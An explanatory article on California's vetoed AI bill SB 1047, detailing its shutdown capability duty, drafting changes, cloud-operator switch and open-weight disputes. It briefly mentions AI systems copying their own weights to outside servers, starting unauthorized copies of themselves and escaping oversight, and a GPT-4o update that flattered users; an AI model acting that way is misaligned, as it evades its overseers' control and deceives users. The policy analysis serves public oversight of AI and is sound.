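# Shutdown and enforcement provisions of California's vetoed AI bill SB 1047

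## What SB 1047 covered and how it passed

Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have placed safety duties on the companies that train the most expensive AI models. It would have required these developers to be able to shut their models down and allowed the state attorney general to take them to court. Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, wrote the bill. Both houses of the state legislature passed it in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, so it never took effect.

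Senator Scott Wiener had outlined the idea in an earlier bill, SB 294. As described in his office's announcement, *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, that bill would have required AI laboratories to test their most advanced models and tell the state how they planned to respond if the tests revealed risks. Three advocacy groups sponsored SB 1047, which in California means that they promoted it from outside the legislature. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the lobbying arm of a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from AI, and Encode Justice is a youth-led group. The third sponsor, Economic Security California Action, complained that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to computing power and large models, in a letter to legislators that CalMatters reproduces in *SB 1047* (2024), a collection of the bill's official record.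 As a remedy, the group pointed to a rule in the early drafts that required cloud companies and developers of the largest models to publish their prices and barred them from price discrimination. The final text dropped that rule but kept CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster meant to widen access for researchers and startups.

The other two sponsors were worried about catastrophes. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), includes a finding that AI without proper human control could help people create and spread biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, as well as weapons for cyberattack. Some supporters also feared that people would lose control of the models themselves. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), opens with a letter in which current and former employees of AI companies listed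 "the loss of control of autonomous AI systems" among the dangers. The Center for AI Safety quoted a warning from METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, that it was no longer obvious that systems more capable than the Claude and GPT-4 of the time would be unable to copy themselves or cause catastrophic harm.

Encode Justice told legislators that models large enough to fall under SB 1047 did not yet publicly exist. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group that opposed the bill, said developers would have to write "speculative fiction" about threats with no basis in reality.

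### Models, developers and harms

Nearly every duty in the bill depended on the definition of a *covered model*. Training an AI model adjusts its numerical parameters, called weights, through arithmetic operations, and the number of operations is a rough measure of the scale of the effort. Under the California Legislature's final text, a new model was covered if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Fine-tuning an existing covered model, which means training it further on additional data, also produced a covered model if it used at least 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Developers would have made their own reasonable assessment of the cost, using the average market price of cloud computing when the work began.

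The cost threshold affected how many operations a training run needed to be covered. A run of 10^26 operations costs $100 million when one dollar buys 10^18 operations. If the price of computing halved, the same run would cost $50 million and the model would fall outside the bill. A developer would then have to pass 2×10^26 operations to come under it. From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency would have reset the operation counts by regulation each year, but it could not have changed the dollar amounts, which were adjusted only for inflation. As computing got cheaper, the bill would therefore have covered only ever larger training runs, whatever operation count the agency set.

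The term *covered model derivative* included exact copies of a covered model, copies changed without fine-tuning (for instance, by connecting them to new tools or removing their safeguards), and copies combined with other software. It also included copies fine-tuned with no more than 3×10^25 operations, but that clause was oddly drafted. Read literally, it applied only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, so a copy that a small company fine-tuned for a few thousand dollars did not count unless it was combined with other software.

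The bill defined a *developer* as an individual, company or other nongovernmental group that carried out the initial training of a covered model, or fine-tuned one heavily enough to make a new covered model. A startup that adapted another company's model below that level did not become a developer.

What developers had to guard against was *critical harm*, which the bill set very high. It meant one of the following, if a covered model or derivative caused it or materially enabled it:

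- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where the model conducted the attack or gave precise instructions for it;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model acting with limited human oversight, in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it;
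- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The definition left out harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. It also left out harm from a covered model combined with other software, if the model did not materially add to what that software could do.

The bill also applied to companies that rent out computing clusters. It defined a *computing cluster* as a set of machines that is connected by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, has a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second, and can be used to train AI. At that minimum speed, a cluster would take 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days, to reach the covered-model threshold of 10^26 operations. Real training runs fall well short of the theoretical maximum, and at 40 percent of it the same job would take about 29 days. Reaching the fine-tuning threshold of 3×10^25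 operations would take about three and a half days at full speed. A cluster a tenth as fast could still train a covered model in about 116 days at full speed. Its operator would have had no duties under the bill, though the developer who used it would have.

### The duties

The bill required each developer to adopt a *safety and security protocol*, a written plan for managing a model's risks from training onwards, before training began. The developer had to follow the protocol as written, review it yearly and publish it with redactions for trade secrets, confidential information and public safety. It also had to secure the model against theft and misuse, and be able to shut it down. Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance, the developer had to test whether it could cause critical harm and keep records detailed enough for outsiders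 to repeat the tests. The bill prohibited release if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked compliance every year. Developers had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights, to the attorney general. Developers could not silence or punish employees who reported violations or dangerous models to the state. Cluster operators had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and assess whether those customers intended to train one.

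### From introduction to veto

The bill was vetoed less than eight months after it was introduced. The dates and committee votes below come from the legislative history compiled by LegiPlex, a bill-tracking service.

| Date in 2024 | Step |
|---|---|
| 7 February | Wiener introduces the bill in the Senate |
| 2 April | Senate Judiciary Committee approves it, 9–0 |
| 23 April | Senate Governmental Organization Committee approves it, 11–0 |
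| 16 May | Senate Appropriations Committee approves it, 5–0 |
| 21 May | Senate passes it, 32–1 |
| 5 June | Wiener's first amendments in the Assembly |
| 18 June | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee approves it, 8–0; amendments follow on 20 June |
| 2 July | Assembly Judiciary Committee approves it, 9–1; amendments follow on 3 July |
| 15 August | Assembly Appropriations Committee approves it, 11–3; amendments follow on 19 and 22 August |
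| 28 August | Assembly passes it, 48–16 |
| 29 August | Senate accepts the Assembly's amendments, 30–9 |
| 9 September | The bill goes to the governor |
| 29 September | Newsom vetoes it |

The bill that reached Newsom differed a good deal from the one the first committee saw. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes the March version, which had no cost threshold and covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, as well as any other model likely to perform as well on common benchmarks. Developers could avoid most of the duties if they could reasonably exclude the possibility that a model had dangerous capabilities and certified this under penalty of perjury.

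The final text had no such exemption, but its duties were lighter. The August amendments replaced certification under penalty of perjury with a signed statement of compliance, and they removed the Frontier Model Division, the regulator that earlier drafts would have created. According to the official Senate analysis in the CalMatters collection, the Assembly's changes "drastically narrow the requirements imposed on developers". That is fair on the whole, but the August amendments also moved the start of yearly audits from 2028 to 2026.

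Votes against the bill in the Senate rose from one in May to nine in August, but the bill kept nearly all of its original supporters there. Six of the eight new opponents had not voted in May. The other two, Josh Becker and Rosilicie Ochoa Bogh, switched from aye to no.

The official roll call for the Assembly vote on SB 1047, in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024), lists 48 ayes and 16 noes by name. Contemporary accounts gave different counts. Ghaffary (2024), reporting for Bloomberg that evening, and the Los Angeles Times's *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) both gave 41–9. Campus Technology's *California Passes AI Safety Legislation, Awaits Governor's Signature* (2024) gave 45–15, and *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, gave 49–15.

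The Assembly's rules probably account for the different counts. As Micheli (2022) explains in *Vote Changes in the California Legislature*, members may add or change votes until the day's session adjourns, as long as the outcome stays the same. A bill needs 41 votes to pass the 80-seat Assembly, so the earliest figure looks like the count at the moment of passage, before absent members added their votes. Wiener's figure and the official one both total 64, which would fit one member switching from aye to no. But the Journal records no changed vote on SB 1047, though it records one on another bill that day, so the one-vote difference remains unexplained.

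### Being able to stop, planning to stop, being told to stop

Three separate parts of the bill's final text dealt with stopping a model, and the arguments over the bill are hard to follow without distinguishing these parts.

Before training began, the developer had to be able to carry out a *full shutdown* promptly. In the final version, that meant halting the training of a covered model and the running of every covered model and derivative under the developer's control. Cluster operators needed a similar ability to shut down the machines their customers were using. This shutdown capability depends on a company's engineering and organization, not on whether anyone else has the authority to order it to stop.

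The bill also required the safety and security protocol to describe in detail the conditions under which the developer would carry out a full shutdown, but it let the developer choose those conditions.

Halt power is the legal authority of an official or a court to make a developer stop training, running or offering a model. The final bill gave this power to the courts. The attorney general could sue over a violation and ask for an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it, but could not order a shutdown directly.

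Suppose a developer's protocol promised a full shutdown if the model ever copied its own weights to an outside server, and the company kept the model running after it did so. The company would have met the bill's requirement to be able to shut the model down, but it would have broken the requirement to follow its protocol as written, and the attorney general could have sued on that ground. If the protocol had contained no such promise, the company would still have had to report the incident within 72 hours, but to get the model stopped, the attorney general would have had to prove another violation, such as offering a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

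The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis called the required capability a "kill switch". The nickname fits the first provision well enough, though the developer would have controlled the switch.

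## The duty to be able to shut a model down

Section 22603(a)(2) of the final bill, the provision behind the "kill switch" nickname, required a developer to "implement the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" before beginning the initial training of a covered model. The final text, reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI laws as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), defined "full shutdown" but not "promptly".

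The bill set no deadline for completing a shutdown, although it gave developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and 30 days to publish a material change to their safety and security protocol. A company whose system stopped everything in ten minutes and one whose system needed two days could both have claimed to comply until a court disagreed. California's Government Operations Agency might have narrowed this range through guidance, which it had to issue by 2027 and every year after that, and which could spell out developers' duties in more detail. Developers had to consider this guidance, along with industry best practices, but the bill did not require them to follow it.

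According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a guide to the August text, the bill did not prescribe how to carry out a full shutdown. A developer could have cut the power to its servers or stopped the software that passes users' requests to the model. Either way, it would have needed an up-to-date record of where every copy was running and someone with the authority to order a shutdown at any hour.

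Developers needed the shutdown capability before training began because it had to be able to stop a training run, among other things. They also had to maintain it. They had to re-evaluate their safeguards and capabilities every year, and the yearly audit covered this duty along with the others. But the bill did not require developers to rehearse a shutdown, so an auditor might have had only a company's documents to review.

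### How the definition changed

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists twelve versions of SB 1047. Legislators rewrote the definition of full shutdown three times between the 8 April version and the final one.

| Draft | What had to stop | Whose copies counted |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April | A covered model, with all copies and derivatives | Those on computers held by "a person" |
| 5 June | The same | Those on computers held by the original developer or a cluster operator, except models licensed on standard terms |
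| 20 June | "Any of" training, a covered model, and derivatives | For derivatives, those a developer controlled |
| 19 August, kept in the final text | "All of" training, a covered model, and derivatives | For models and derivatives alike, those a developer controlled |

The 8 April draft of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) had the broadest definition of a full shutdown. It required stopping a covered model and all its copies and derivatives on every computer and storage device in the "custody, control, or possession of a person", where a person was any individual, company or other nongovernmental group. Taken literally, this meant a developer needed some way to stop the model on a stranger's computer. If the stranger had downloaded a copy, the developer would have had to build a switch into the model itself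 and hope that nobody removed it. The drafters may have meant only devices held by the person carrying out the shutdown, but the draft did not say so.

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), as amended on 5 June, replaced "a person" with the developer of the original model or the operator of a computing cluster. The shutdown duty no longer covered a copy on somebody's office server, but it still covered one that another company ran in a very large cloud data centre, because the machines belonged to a cluster operator. The same amendments narrowed the meaning of a derivative. Under the April draft, a modified copy remained a derivative however much further training it had received. From 5 June, it stopped being one if the fine-tuning used more than 25 percent of the computing power used to train the original, or 2.5×10^25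 operations for a model trained with 10^26.

The June draft also made an exception for models that people obtained under a licence "not granted by the licensor on a discretionary basis" and not separately negotiated. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* attributes the exception to a worry among supporters of open-source models that only the developer of a closed model could ever perform a full shutdown. An open-source licence fits the exception because it offers everyone the same terms. But the click-through terms of an online chatbot are not separately negotiated either, so a company might have argued that the exception covered its main commercial product. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, called the exclusions "unnecessarily difficult to interpret" and insufficient.

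The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted that complaint in its June analysis and rewrote the definition. Its amendments, printed on 20 June, dropped the licence exception and the references to computers. A full shutdown now meant stopping "any of" three things: the training of a covered model, a covered model, and all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer. Earlier definitions had not mentioned training. The committee said developers could now build the capability into the hardware that trained or ran a model instead of the model itself, and it promised the open-source community that downloaded models would not contain "an immutable kill switch".

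The new list had two weaknesses. First, the words "any of" suggested that stopping one item was enough, and the European Audiovisual Observatory summarized the definition that way, as either training, or a covered model, or the derivatives. On that reading, a developer might have complied if it could halt its training runs but not the product its customers were using. Second, the draft applied the test of control only to derivatives. An unmodified copy counted as a derivative, so the definition already excluded most copies in other people's hands, but the wording did not make clear what happened if the covered model itself left the developer's control.

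The California Legislature's draft of 3 July kept this definition. The amendments of 19 August, which CalMatters reproduces alongside the old wording, changed "any" to "all" and limited the shutdown of covered models, too, to those a developer controlled. These changes fixed both faults, and they meant the duty did not cover released or stolen copies that the developer no longer controlled.

The final definition also made a full shutdown much broader. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* interprets it as including all the covered models and derivatives that a developer controls. On that reading, a company with three covered models would have needed to be able to stop all three, including copies that only its own staff used. The text uses the singular "a covered model", so a court could have adopted a narrower reading, in which a full shutdown applied to only one model and its derivatives.

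### The exemption for models judged safe in advance

In the early drafts, a developer could avoid the shutdown duty by showing that its model was safe, which the 8 April draft called a *positive safety determination*. The developer had to be able to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. A hazardous capability was one that made it significantly easier to create mass-casualty weapons or cause disasters of similar gravity. In making the determination, the developer had to leave a margin for safety and account for later modifications to the model.

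A developer had two chances to qualify. Before training, it could compare the planned model with either a smaller model that "manifestly" lacked hazardous capabilities or one that already had a positive safety determination. It qualified if the planned model would score lower on all relevant benchmarks and be no more capable in general. If the planned model did not qualify, the developer had to build the shutdown capability and take on the other duties before training began. It could then test the finished model and make the determination if the results were good enough. The shutdown duty lasted only "until" that determination, so the developer could have removed the capability just as the model went on sale.

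Under the draft, a developer that made an honest mistake in judging its model safe still complied if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it had met the duties it had skipped. This was odd because the bill had excused these developers from preparing for a shutdown, though they were the most likely to need one quickly.

The 16 April draft renamed the exemption a *limited duty exemption* but kept the same test (California Legislature, *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). The 5 June draft relaxed the test from excluding the possibility of a hazardous capability to giving "reasonable assurance" that the model had none, and added that this did not mean full or practical certainty.

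The Chamber of Commerce objected that the scheme was circular. To claim the exemption, a developer had to know what the model could do, which required training and testing it. But the Chamber argued that the developer could not train the model until it had made the determination. It said this put developers in "a perpetual catch-22" and would prevent them from training frontier models at all.

The Chamber was right that nobody can test a model that does not exist yet, and comparing it with older models only replaced testing with prediction. But the Chamber's conclusion was wrong. Under the 5 June text, a developer "may determine" that a model qualified for the exemption. A developer that did not claim it could still train the model, as long as it accepted the duties and no unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. Without the exemption, the developer had to build a shutdown capability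 and write a protocol, which fell well short of a ban.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection agreed that the exemption was confusing. It also reasoned that, because the bill treated models above a certain scale as inherently risky, it made "little sense" to exempt some of them completely. The committee removed the exemption, and from 20 June the bill required every developer of a covered model to have a shutdown capability. The Chamber's criticism had therefore helped to broaden the duty it criticized. The change affected fewer models than it would have in April, however, because a $100 million cost threshold had been added to the bill on 5 June.

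A smaller version of the testing problem remained until August, because developers still had to name, before training, the specific tests and results that would show a model to be safe. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, by Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, explains that testing can be iterative and that a developer may not be able to specify every test at the start. The August amendments instead required a record of specific tests before release. The shutdown duty still applied before training; a company can prepare to stop a model without knowing what the model will be able to do.

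### The developer's own conditions

The bill would have let each developer decide when to shut a model down and set out those conditions in its safety and security protocol. A developer could have listed, for example, the theft of the model's weights, an attempt by the model to copy itself, or a test result above some score.

Earlier drafts were a little firmer. In April the protocol had to describe the conditions that "would require the execution of a full shutdown" and meet any further criteria that the proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division, set out in guidance. The regulator could perhaps have used that power to ask for particular triggers. The June committee amendments removed that power and replaced "would require" with the softer "would enact".

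The final bill still placed some limits on a developer's choice of shutdown conditions. The protocol had to state its requirements objectively and in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the company had followed them. A promise to shut down "if the risks become too great" would probably not have met that standard. The protocol also had to make compliance a condition of training and operating the model. In judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could consider the quality of its protocol and compare it with those of companies with similarly powerful models. The attorney general could therefore have argued that a developer with far weaker conditions than its competitors had not taken reasonable care, though the comparison would have helped very little if all the leading companies had chosen weak conditions.

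A developer could also change its protocol, which had to describe how it could be modified. The developer had 30 days after a material change to publish the new version, so it could have relaxed a shutdown condition and told the public a month later. If it redacted the condition, the attorney general could still ask for the full text.

Policies that AI companies published voluntarily in 2025 suggest what such conditions might have looked like. Under the 2025 versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, if a model turned out to need stronger safeguards than the company had in place, and interim measures could not reduce the risk enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model and replace it with a less capable one. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) provided for a temporary full shutdown of a system if keeping it running would materially and unjustifiably raise the likelihood of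 a catastrophe.

Anthropic's condition is easier for an outsider to check because it depends on tests of what the model can do and on a list of safeguards, though the company still judged whether the interim measures were enough. It provided for withdrawing one model while others kept running, which was not a full shutdown on the broad reading of the final bill. xAI's condition is closer to a shutdown in the bill's sense, but it depends almost entirely on the company's opinion of what is unjustifiable. As written, it would probably have been too vague for SB 1047.

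### When other systems depend on the model

The August amendments added a requirement that a developer carrying out a shutdown "take into account, as appropriate," the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. The bill defined critical infrastructure as systems whose loss would debilitate security, the economy, public health or safety in the state.

Suppose a covered model runs on its developer's servers and helps an electricity company manage a power grid. Every few minutes, it forecasts demand and recommends which power stations should raise or lower their output. During a heatwave, the developer discovers that criminals are using the same model to attack hospitals' computer systems, which the developer's protocol lists as a condition for a full shutdown. Stopping every copy at once would take away the criminals' main tool, but it would also leave the grid's operators without forecasts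 during the heatwave. If they have no other way to balance supply and demand, there may be blackouts.

The clause would have required the developer to consider the grid, but it did not specify what to do. The developer might have cut off the public first and kept the electricity company's copy running for an hour while engineers switched to manual control. The clause's mention of "particular covered model derivatives" suggests that legislators had this kind of sequence in mind. But the full shutdown would have been incomplete while that copy was running, and the developer would still have needed the ability to complete one "promptly". The bill did not specify how long a developer could delay a full shutdown to protect the grid.

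Most of the useful work would have to happen before an emergency. The developer would need to know which customers ran essential services, and those customers would need a backup that did not depend on the same model. SB 1047 required neither. It made the developer consider the consequences at the moment of shutdown, when it would have had the least time to address them.

### The cloud operator's switch

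The bill also covered the rented machines on which many developers train and run their models. Section 22604(a)(6) required the operator of a computing cluster to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown of any resources" that a customer was using to train or run models. The duty applied when a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model.

The cluster operator's switch would have mattered if a developer refused to stop its own model or could not, perhaps because an intruder had locked its engineers out. Unlike the developer's, this switch applied to machines, so the operator did not need to understand or even identify the software on them. It also included any model the customer was training or running there, even one that was not a "covered model" under the bill. It would have reached a company that used a large cluster to run someone else's model, but not one that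 rented a small number of machines for the same purpose.

The 5 June draft required the operator to "promptly enact a full shutdown in the event of an emergency", but did not define an emergency. It was also unclear what the operator had to be able to stop, because the draft's definition of a full shutdown extended to computers held by the model's developer, which a cloud company could not switch off. The June committee amendments removed the reference to an emergency and applied the duty to the resources a customer was using. The final wording made the operator's task more realistic, but it fitted awkwardly with the bill's definition of a full shutdown, which still referred to stopping training, models and derivatives, not "resources".

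Without the words about an emergency, the bill did not specify when an operator should shut a model down. Developers had to write down their shutdown conditions, but cluster operators only needed policies and procedures that gave them the capability. The clause about critical infrastructure did not apply to operators either, even though an operator that cut off the imagined grid model would have caused the same blackout as the developer.

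A cloud company would also have had little reason to act on its own. Its customer might have been paying it hundreds of millions of dollars and would probably have sued over a mistaken shutdown, and the bill did not protect the company from such a lawsuit. The company would most likely not have used the switch unless the developer asked for help or a court intervened.

### Whether developers could have done it

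The duty looks achievable for models that a developer hosts itself. People use a hosted model through an app or a programming interface, while its weights stay on servers that the developer owns or rents. If the developer stops answering requests, the service ends for everyone.

Stopping a training run is easier still. Large runs often stop because parts fail, and developers save their progress regularly so they can resume. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions, most of them unplanned, during 54 days of training Meta's largest Llama 3 model, or almost nine a day.

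OpenAI's withdrawal of a ChatGPT update in April 2025 shows how quickly a company can act on a product with hundreds of millions of users. According to OpenAI's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The update made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. By Sunday the company had decided that something was wrong, and late that night it reduced the problem by changing the standing instructions given to the model in every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable during the switch.

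The episode supports the view that developers can control the models they host, but it was a rollback rather than a full shutdown. OpenAI replaced one version of GPT-4o with another, and people could use ChatGPT throughout. A full shutdown would have had to stop the older version as well, assuming that GPT-4o was large enough to be a covered model. OpenAI has not published enough information to settle that. A full shutdown would have been simpler in one respect, because it involves no replacement, and much of the care in a rollback goes into making sure that the replacement works.

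OpenAI took about a day to restore the old version, but it did not begin until the fourth day after it had started releasing the new one. A faster rollback would not have shortened that wait. For a harm that spreads within hours, the time a company needs to notice the problem and make a decision could matter more than the time it needs to stop the machines, and the bill's word "promptly" applied only to stopping the machines. The written shutdown conditions were the part of SB 1047 most likely, if any was, to speed up the decision, because they would at least have forced a company to think about it in advance.

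Commercial pressure can make it harder to decide to shut a model down. In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it introduced GPT-5, but brought the older model back for paying subscribers within days because many had complained. The company switched the model off easily but had trouble keeping it off, in a case with no emergency and a newer model already in place. On the broad reading of the final text, a full shutdown would have left customers with none of the developer's covered models and the developer with little of the income from them.

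Hosting arrangements could also complicate a shutdown. Several leading developers also sell their models through other companies' cloud platforms, such as Amazon's and Microsoft's. To stop every copy it controlled, a developer would have needed contracts and technical links that let it withdraw the model from those platforms. Large companies routinely make such arrangements, but they take time to set up, which is a good reason to require them before training begins.

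## Which copies of a model a shutdown would reach

The final bill limited a full shutdown to models and derivatives "controlled by a developer" but did not define control. Earlier drafts had referred to "custody, control, or possession", and the California Legislature kept only control. In ordinary use, a company controls a copy of a model if it can decide whether that copy runs, even if another company owns the machine.

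The clause on computing clusters supports this reading. It described the models that a customer ran on rented machines as "under the customer's control".

The phrase "a developer" is less carefully drafted. If Meta released a covered model and Google downloaded it, Google's copy would be held by a developer, because Google trains its own large models. Read literally, the definition would have required Meta to be able to stop that copy. A court would almost certainly have read "a developer" as "the developer", the wording in the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*.

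The table gives the likely answer for six kinds of copy.

| Copy | Did the developer have to be able to stop it? | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Served from the developer's own machines | Yes | None |
| Used only inside the company | Yes | None |
| Hosted by a cloud partner | Usually | What the contract lets the developer do |
| A customer's fine-tuned version on the developer's servers | Probably | Whether it counts as a derivative |
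| Downloaded by someone else | No | None |
| Stolen | No | Rogue copies still on the developer's machines |

The shutdown duty covered purely internal models because it began before training, when a model has no customers. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) pointed out that the July text prohibited commercial and public use of a dangerous model but did not mention private use, which left the status of in-house models unclear. This gap affected only the prohibition, which the final text extended to most internal use. Developers did not have to delete their backups, because a full shutdown only meant stopping a model's operation.

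### Copies on a partner's machines

The 5 June draft expressly included computers "remotely provided by agreement". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection dropped those words later that month. The committee said it wanted to exclude derivatives outside the developer's control, so it probably did not mean to exempt rented machines.

Whether a shutdown would reach a copy is less certain when a cloud company runs the model itself and sells access to its own customers. If the contract lets the developer withdraw the model at short notice, the developer controls that copy. If the contract guarantees the cloud company two years of uninterrupted use, the developer could argue that it no longer controls the copy and need not be able to shut it down. If that argument succeeded, a developer could have reduced its shutdown duty by giving up its contractual right to withdraw the model.

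The bill offered some protection against contracts that would prevent a developer from carrying out its own shutdown conditions. It required that compliance with the developer's protocol be a condition of both operating a model and giving outsiders access to it. Such a contract would have been hard to reconcile with that requirement.

The cloud company's separate duty might not have filled the gap, because it applied only if the company had a very large customer. A cloud company that ran the model itself and sold access to thousands of small buyers might have had no such customer.

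### Copies fine-tuned for less than $10 million

Some developers let customers fine-tune a hosted model. The customer uploads examples, and the developer adjusts the weights and keeps the new version on its own servers. The developer controls that version because it can switch it off at any time. But the shutdown duty applied only to covered models and their derivatives, and the final text made it hard for a fine-tuned copy to count as a derivative.

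Read literally, the clause on fine-tuning excluded any copy fine-tuned for $10 million or less. At a price of one dollar per 10^18 operations, $10 million buys 10^25 operations, so the clause would have covered only copies fine-tuned with between 10^25 and 3×10^25 operations. If that price fell by two-thirds, 3×10^25 operations would cost $10 million, and the clause would cover no copies unless the state raised the upper limit.

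This was almost certainly a drafting mistake. The June and July texts had no minimum cost, so they treated every copy fine-tuned below the limit on operations as a derivative. In August, legislators wanted to reassure small companies, so, as Calvin explains, they added a permanent rule that anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning was not a developer and had no obligations. That rule required a minimum cost in the definition of a covered model. The drafters seem to have copied the same words into the definition of a derivative, where they excluded cheap modifications.

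People close to the bill read it as if it did not contain the mistake. The sponsors' *Section-By-Section Summary* describes a derivative as any copy or modified version of a covered model. In *Guide to SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also assumed that a fine-tuned model remained a derivative until it passed the thresholds.

Taken literally, the text would have let a developer fine-tune its own model slightly and claim that the shutdown duty did not cover the result. In June, the committee had closed a similar loophole in an earlier draft, which exempted derivatives from most requirements and counted unmodified copies as derivatives. Under that draft, a developer could have copied its model onto different hardware and claimed the exemption.

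A court could have avoided the literal result in two ways. It could have held that a lightly fine-tuned copy was still a model "trained using" more than 10^26 operations, and therefore a covered model in its own right. It could also have relied on a separate clause that counted any copy "combined with other software" as a derivative, since a model that answers customers' requests always runs alongside other software. This second reading would have made the fine-tuning clause almost redundant, which courts try to avoid. Under either reading, the developer would probably have needed to be able to stop a customer's version running on the developer's servers.

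### Downloaded and stolen copies

Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model. According to the *Section-By-Section Summary*, developers do not control the copies that other people use after such a release, so they had no duty to be able to shut them down. Some licences let a developer end a user's permission, but that would probably not have amounted to control, because the bill required a practical capability and telling a user to stop gives the developer little practical ability to shut down a copy.

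Wiener (2024) wrote in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* that the shutdown requirement "no longer applies" once a developer has open-sourced a model. That was true of the public's copies, but a company that released its weights and also ran a chatbot on the same model would still have needed to be able to shut down the chatbot.

The shutdown duty did not cover stolen copies or downloaded ones, because the developer did not control them. The bill dealt with theft mainly by trying to prevent it. Developers had to protect their models even against "advanced persistent threats", meaning skilled attackers with large resources. They also had to report a theft, but the reporting duty covered only incidents affecting the covered model or derivatives that the developer controlled. If criminals used a stolen copy a year later, the developer might not have had to report that use.

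A model might also escape its developer's oversight without leaving the developer's machines, for instance by starting unauthorized copies of itself on the company's servers. The committee wrote that developers needed shutdown capabilities only for "rogue models they themselves control". A court would probably have read "control" as the power to cut off the machines. If it meant that the model behaves as the company wishes, the phrase would contradict itself, and the duty would have lapsed just when the developer needed to shut the model down.

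### The open-source objection

Critics of the bill's early drafts argued that the shutdown duty would end open-weight releases. A developer had to be able to stop every copy of its model, they reasoned, but it could not recall weights once people had downloaded them. A developer that released its weights would therefore break the law, or at least take a risk that no sensible company would accept.

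The critics were right that a developer cannot shut down copies of a model whose weights others have downloaded, since people can run them on machines with no internet connection. The argument therefore depended on whether the bill required developers to be able to stop every copy.

The April draft referred to computers held by any "person", which gave good grounds for thinking that a shutdown would reach copies held by others. Wiener denied this in his open letter of 20 May, writing that the requirement applied only to models in the original developer's possession. He intended that limit, but the text had not yet changed. Transformer's news report *Wiener* records his promise that amendments would make the point clear.

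The 5 June draft removed most of the grounds for claiming that the shutdown duty would make open release unlawful. The committee's amendments later that month removed the rest by limiting the duty to derivatives that a developer controlled. Downloaded copies counted as derivatives but were outside the developer's control, so the developer no longer had to be able to shut them down.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) argued on 2 August that the duty still applied to all covered models, "whether in the control of the developer or not", because only the line about derivatives mentioned control. The firm had found a flaw in the wording, which the August amendments fixed, but it overlooked that downloaded copies were derivatives.

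Zoe Lofgren (2024), a Democratic member of Congress from California, wrote on 7 August that no entrepreneur would build a product on an AI system "if the developer could pull the plug at any time". Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, answered that developers had no duty to be able to shut down models outside their possession. This answers her objection for open-weight models, because an entrepreneur who has downloaded the weights does not depend on the developer to keep the model running. Entrepreneurs who use a hosted model already depend on a company that can withdraw it.

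The day after Lofgren's letter, Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024), three organizations that promote or distribute open models, sent Wiener a list of concerns. They worried about the responsibility developers would bear for other people's use of their models, but did not mention the shutdown duty.

### Responsibility for other people's versions

By then the main dispute over open models had moved from the shutdown requirement to liability. At the committee's hearing on 18 June, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024), Ronak Daylami of the California Chamber of Commerce accepted that the amendments helped clarify the scope of a shutdown. But she said the bill still made it "significantly risky" to develop AI in California because of "downstream liability", meaning liability for what others do with a model. In a coalition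 letter, the International Center for Law & Economics (2024) acknowledged that the bill would not ban any existing open-source model, but predicted "a gradual legislated phasing out" of open models near the frontier.

The concern had a basis in the bill's text, which banned releasing a model if it or its derivatives, including versions modified by strangers, posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

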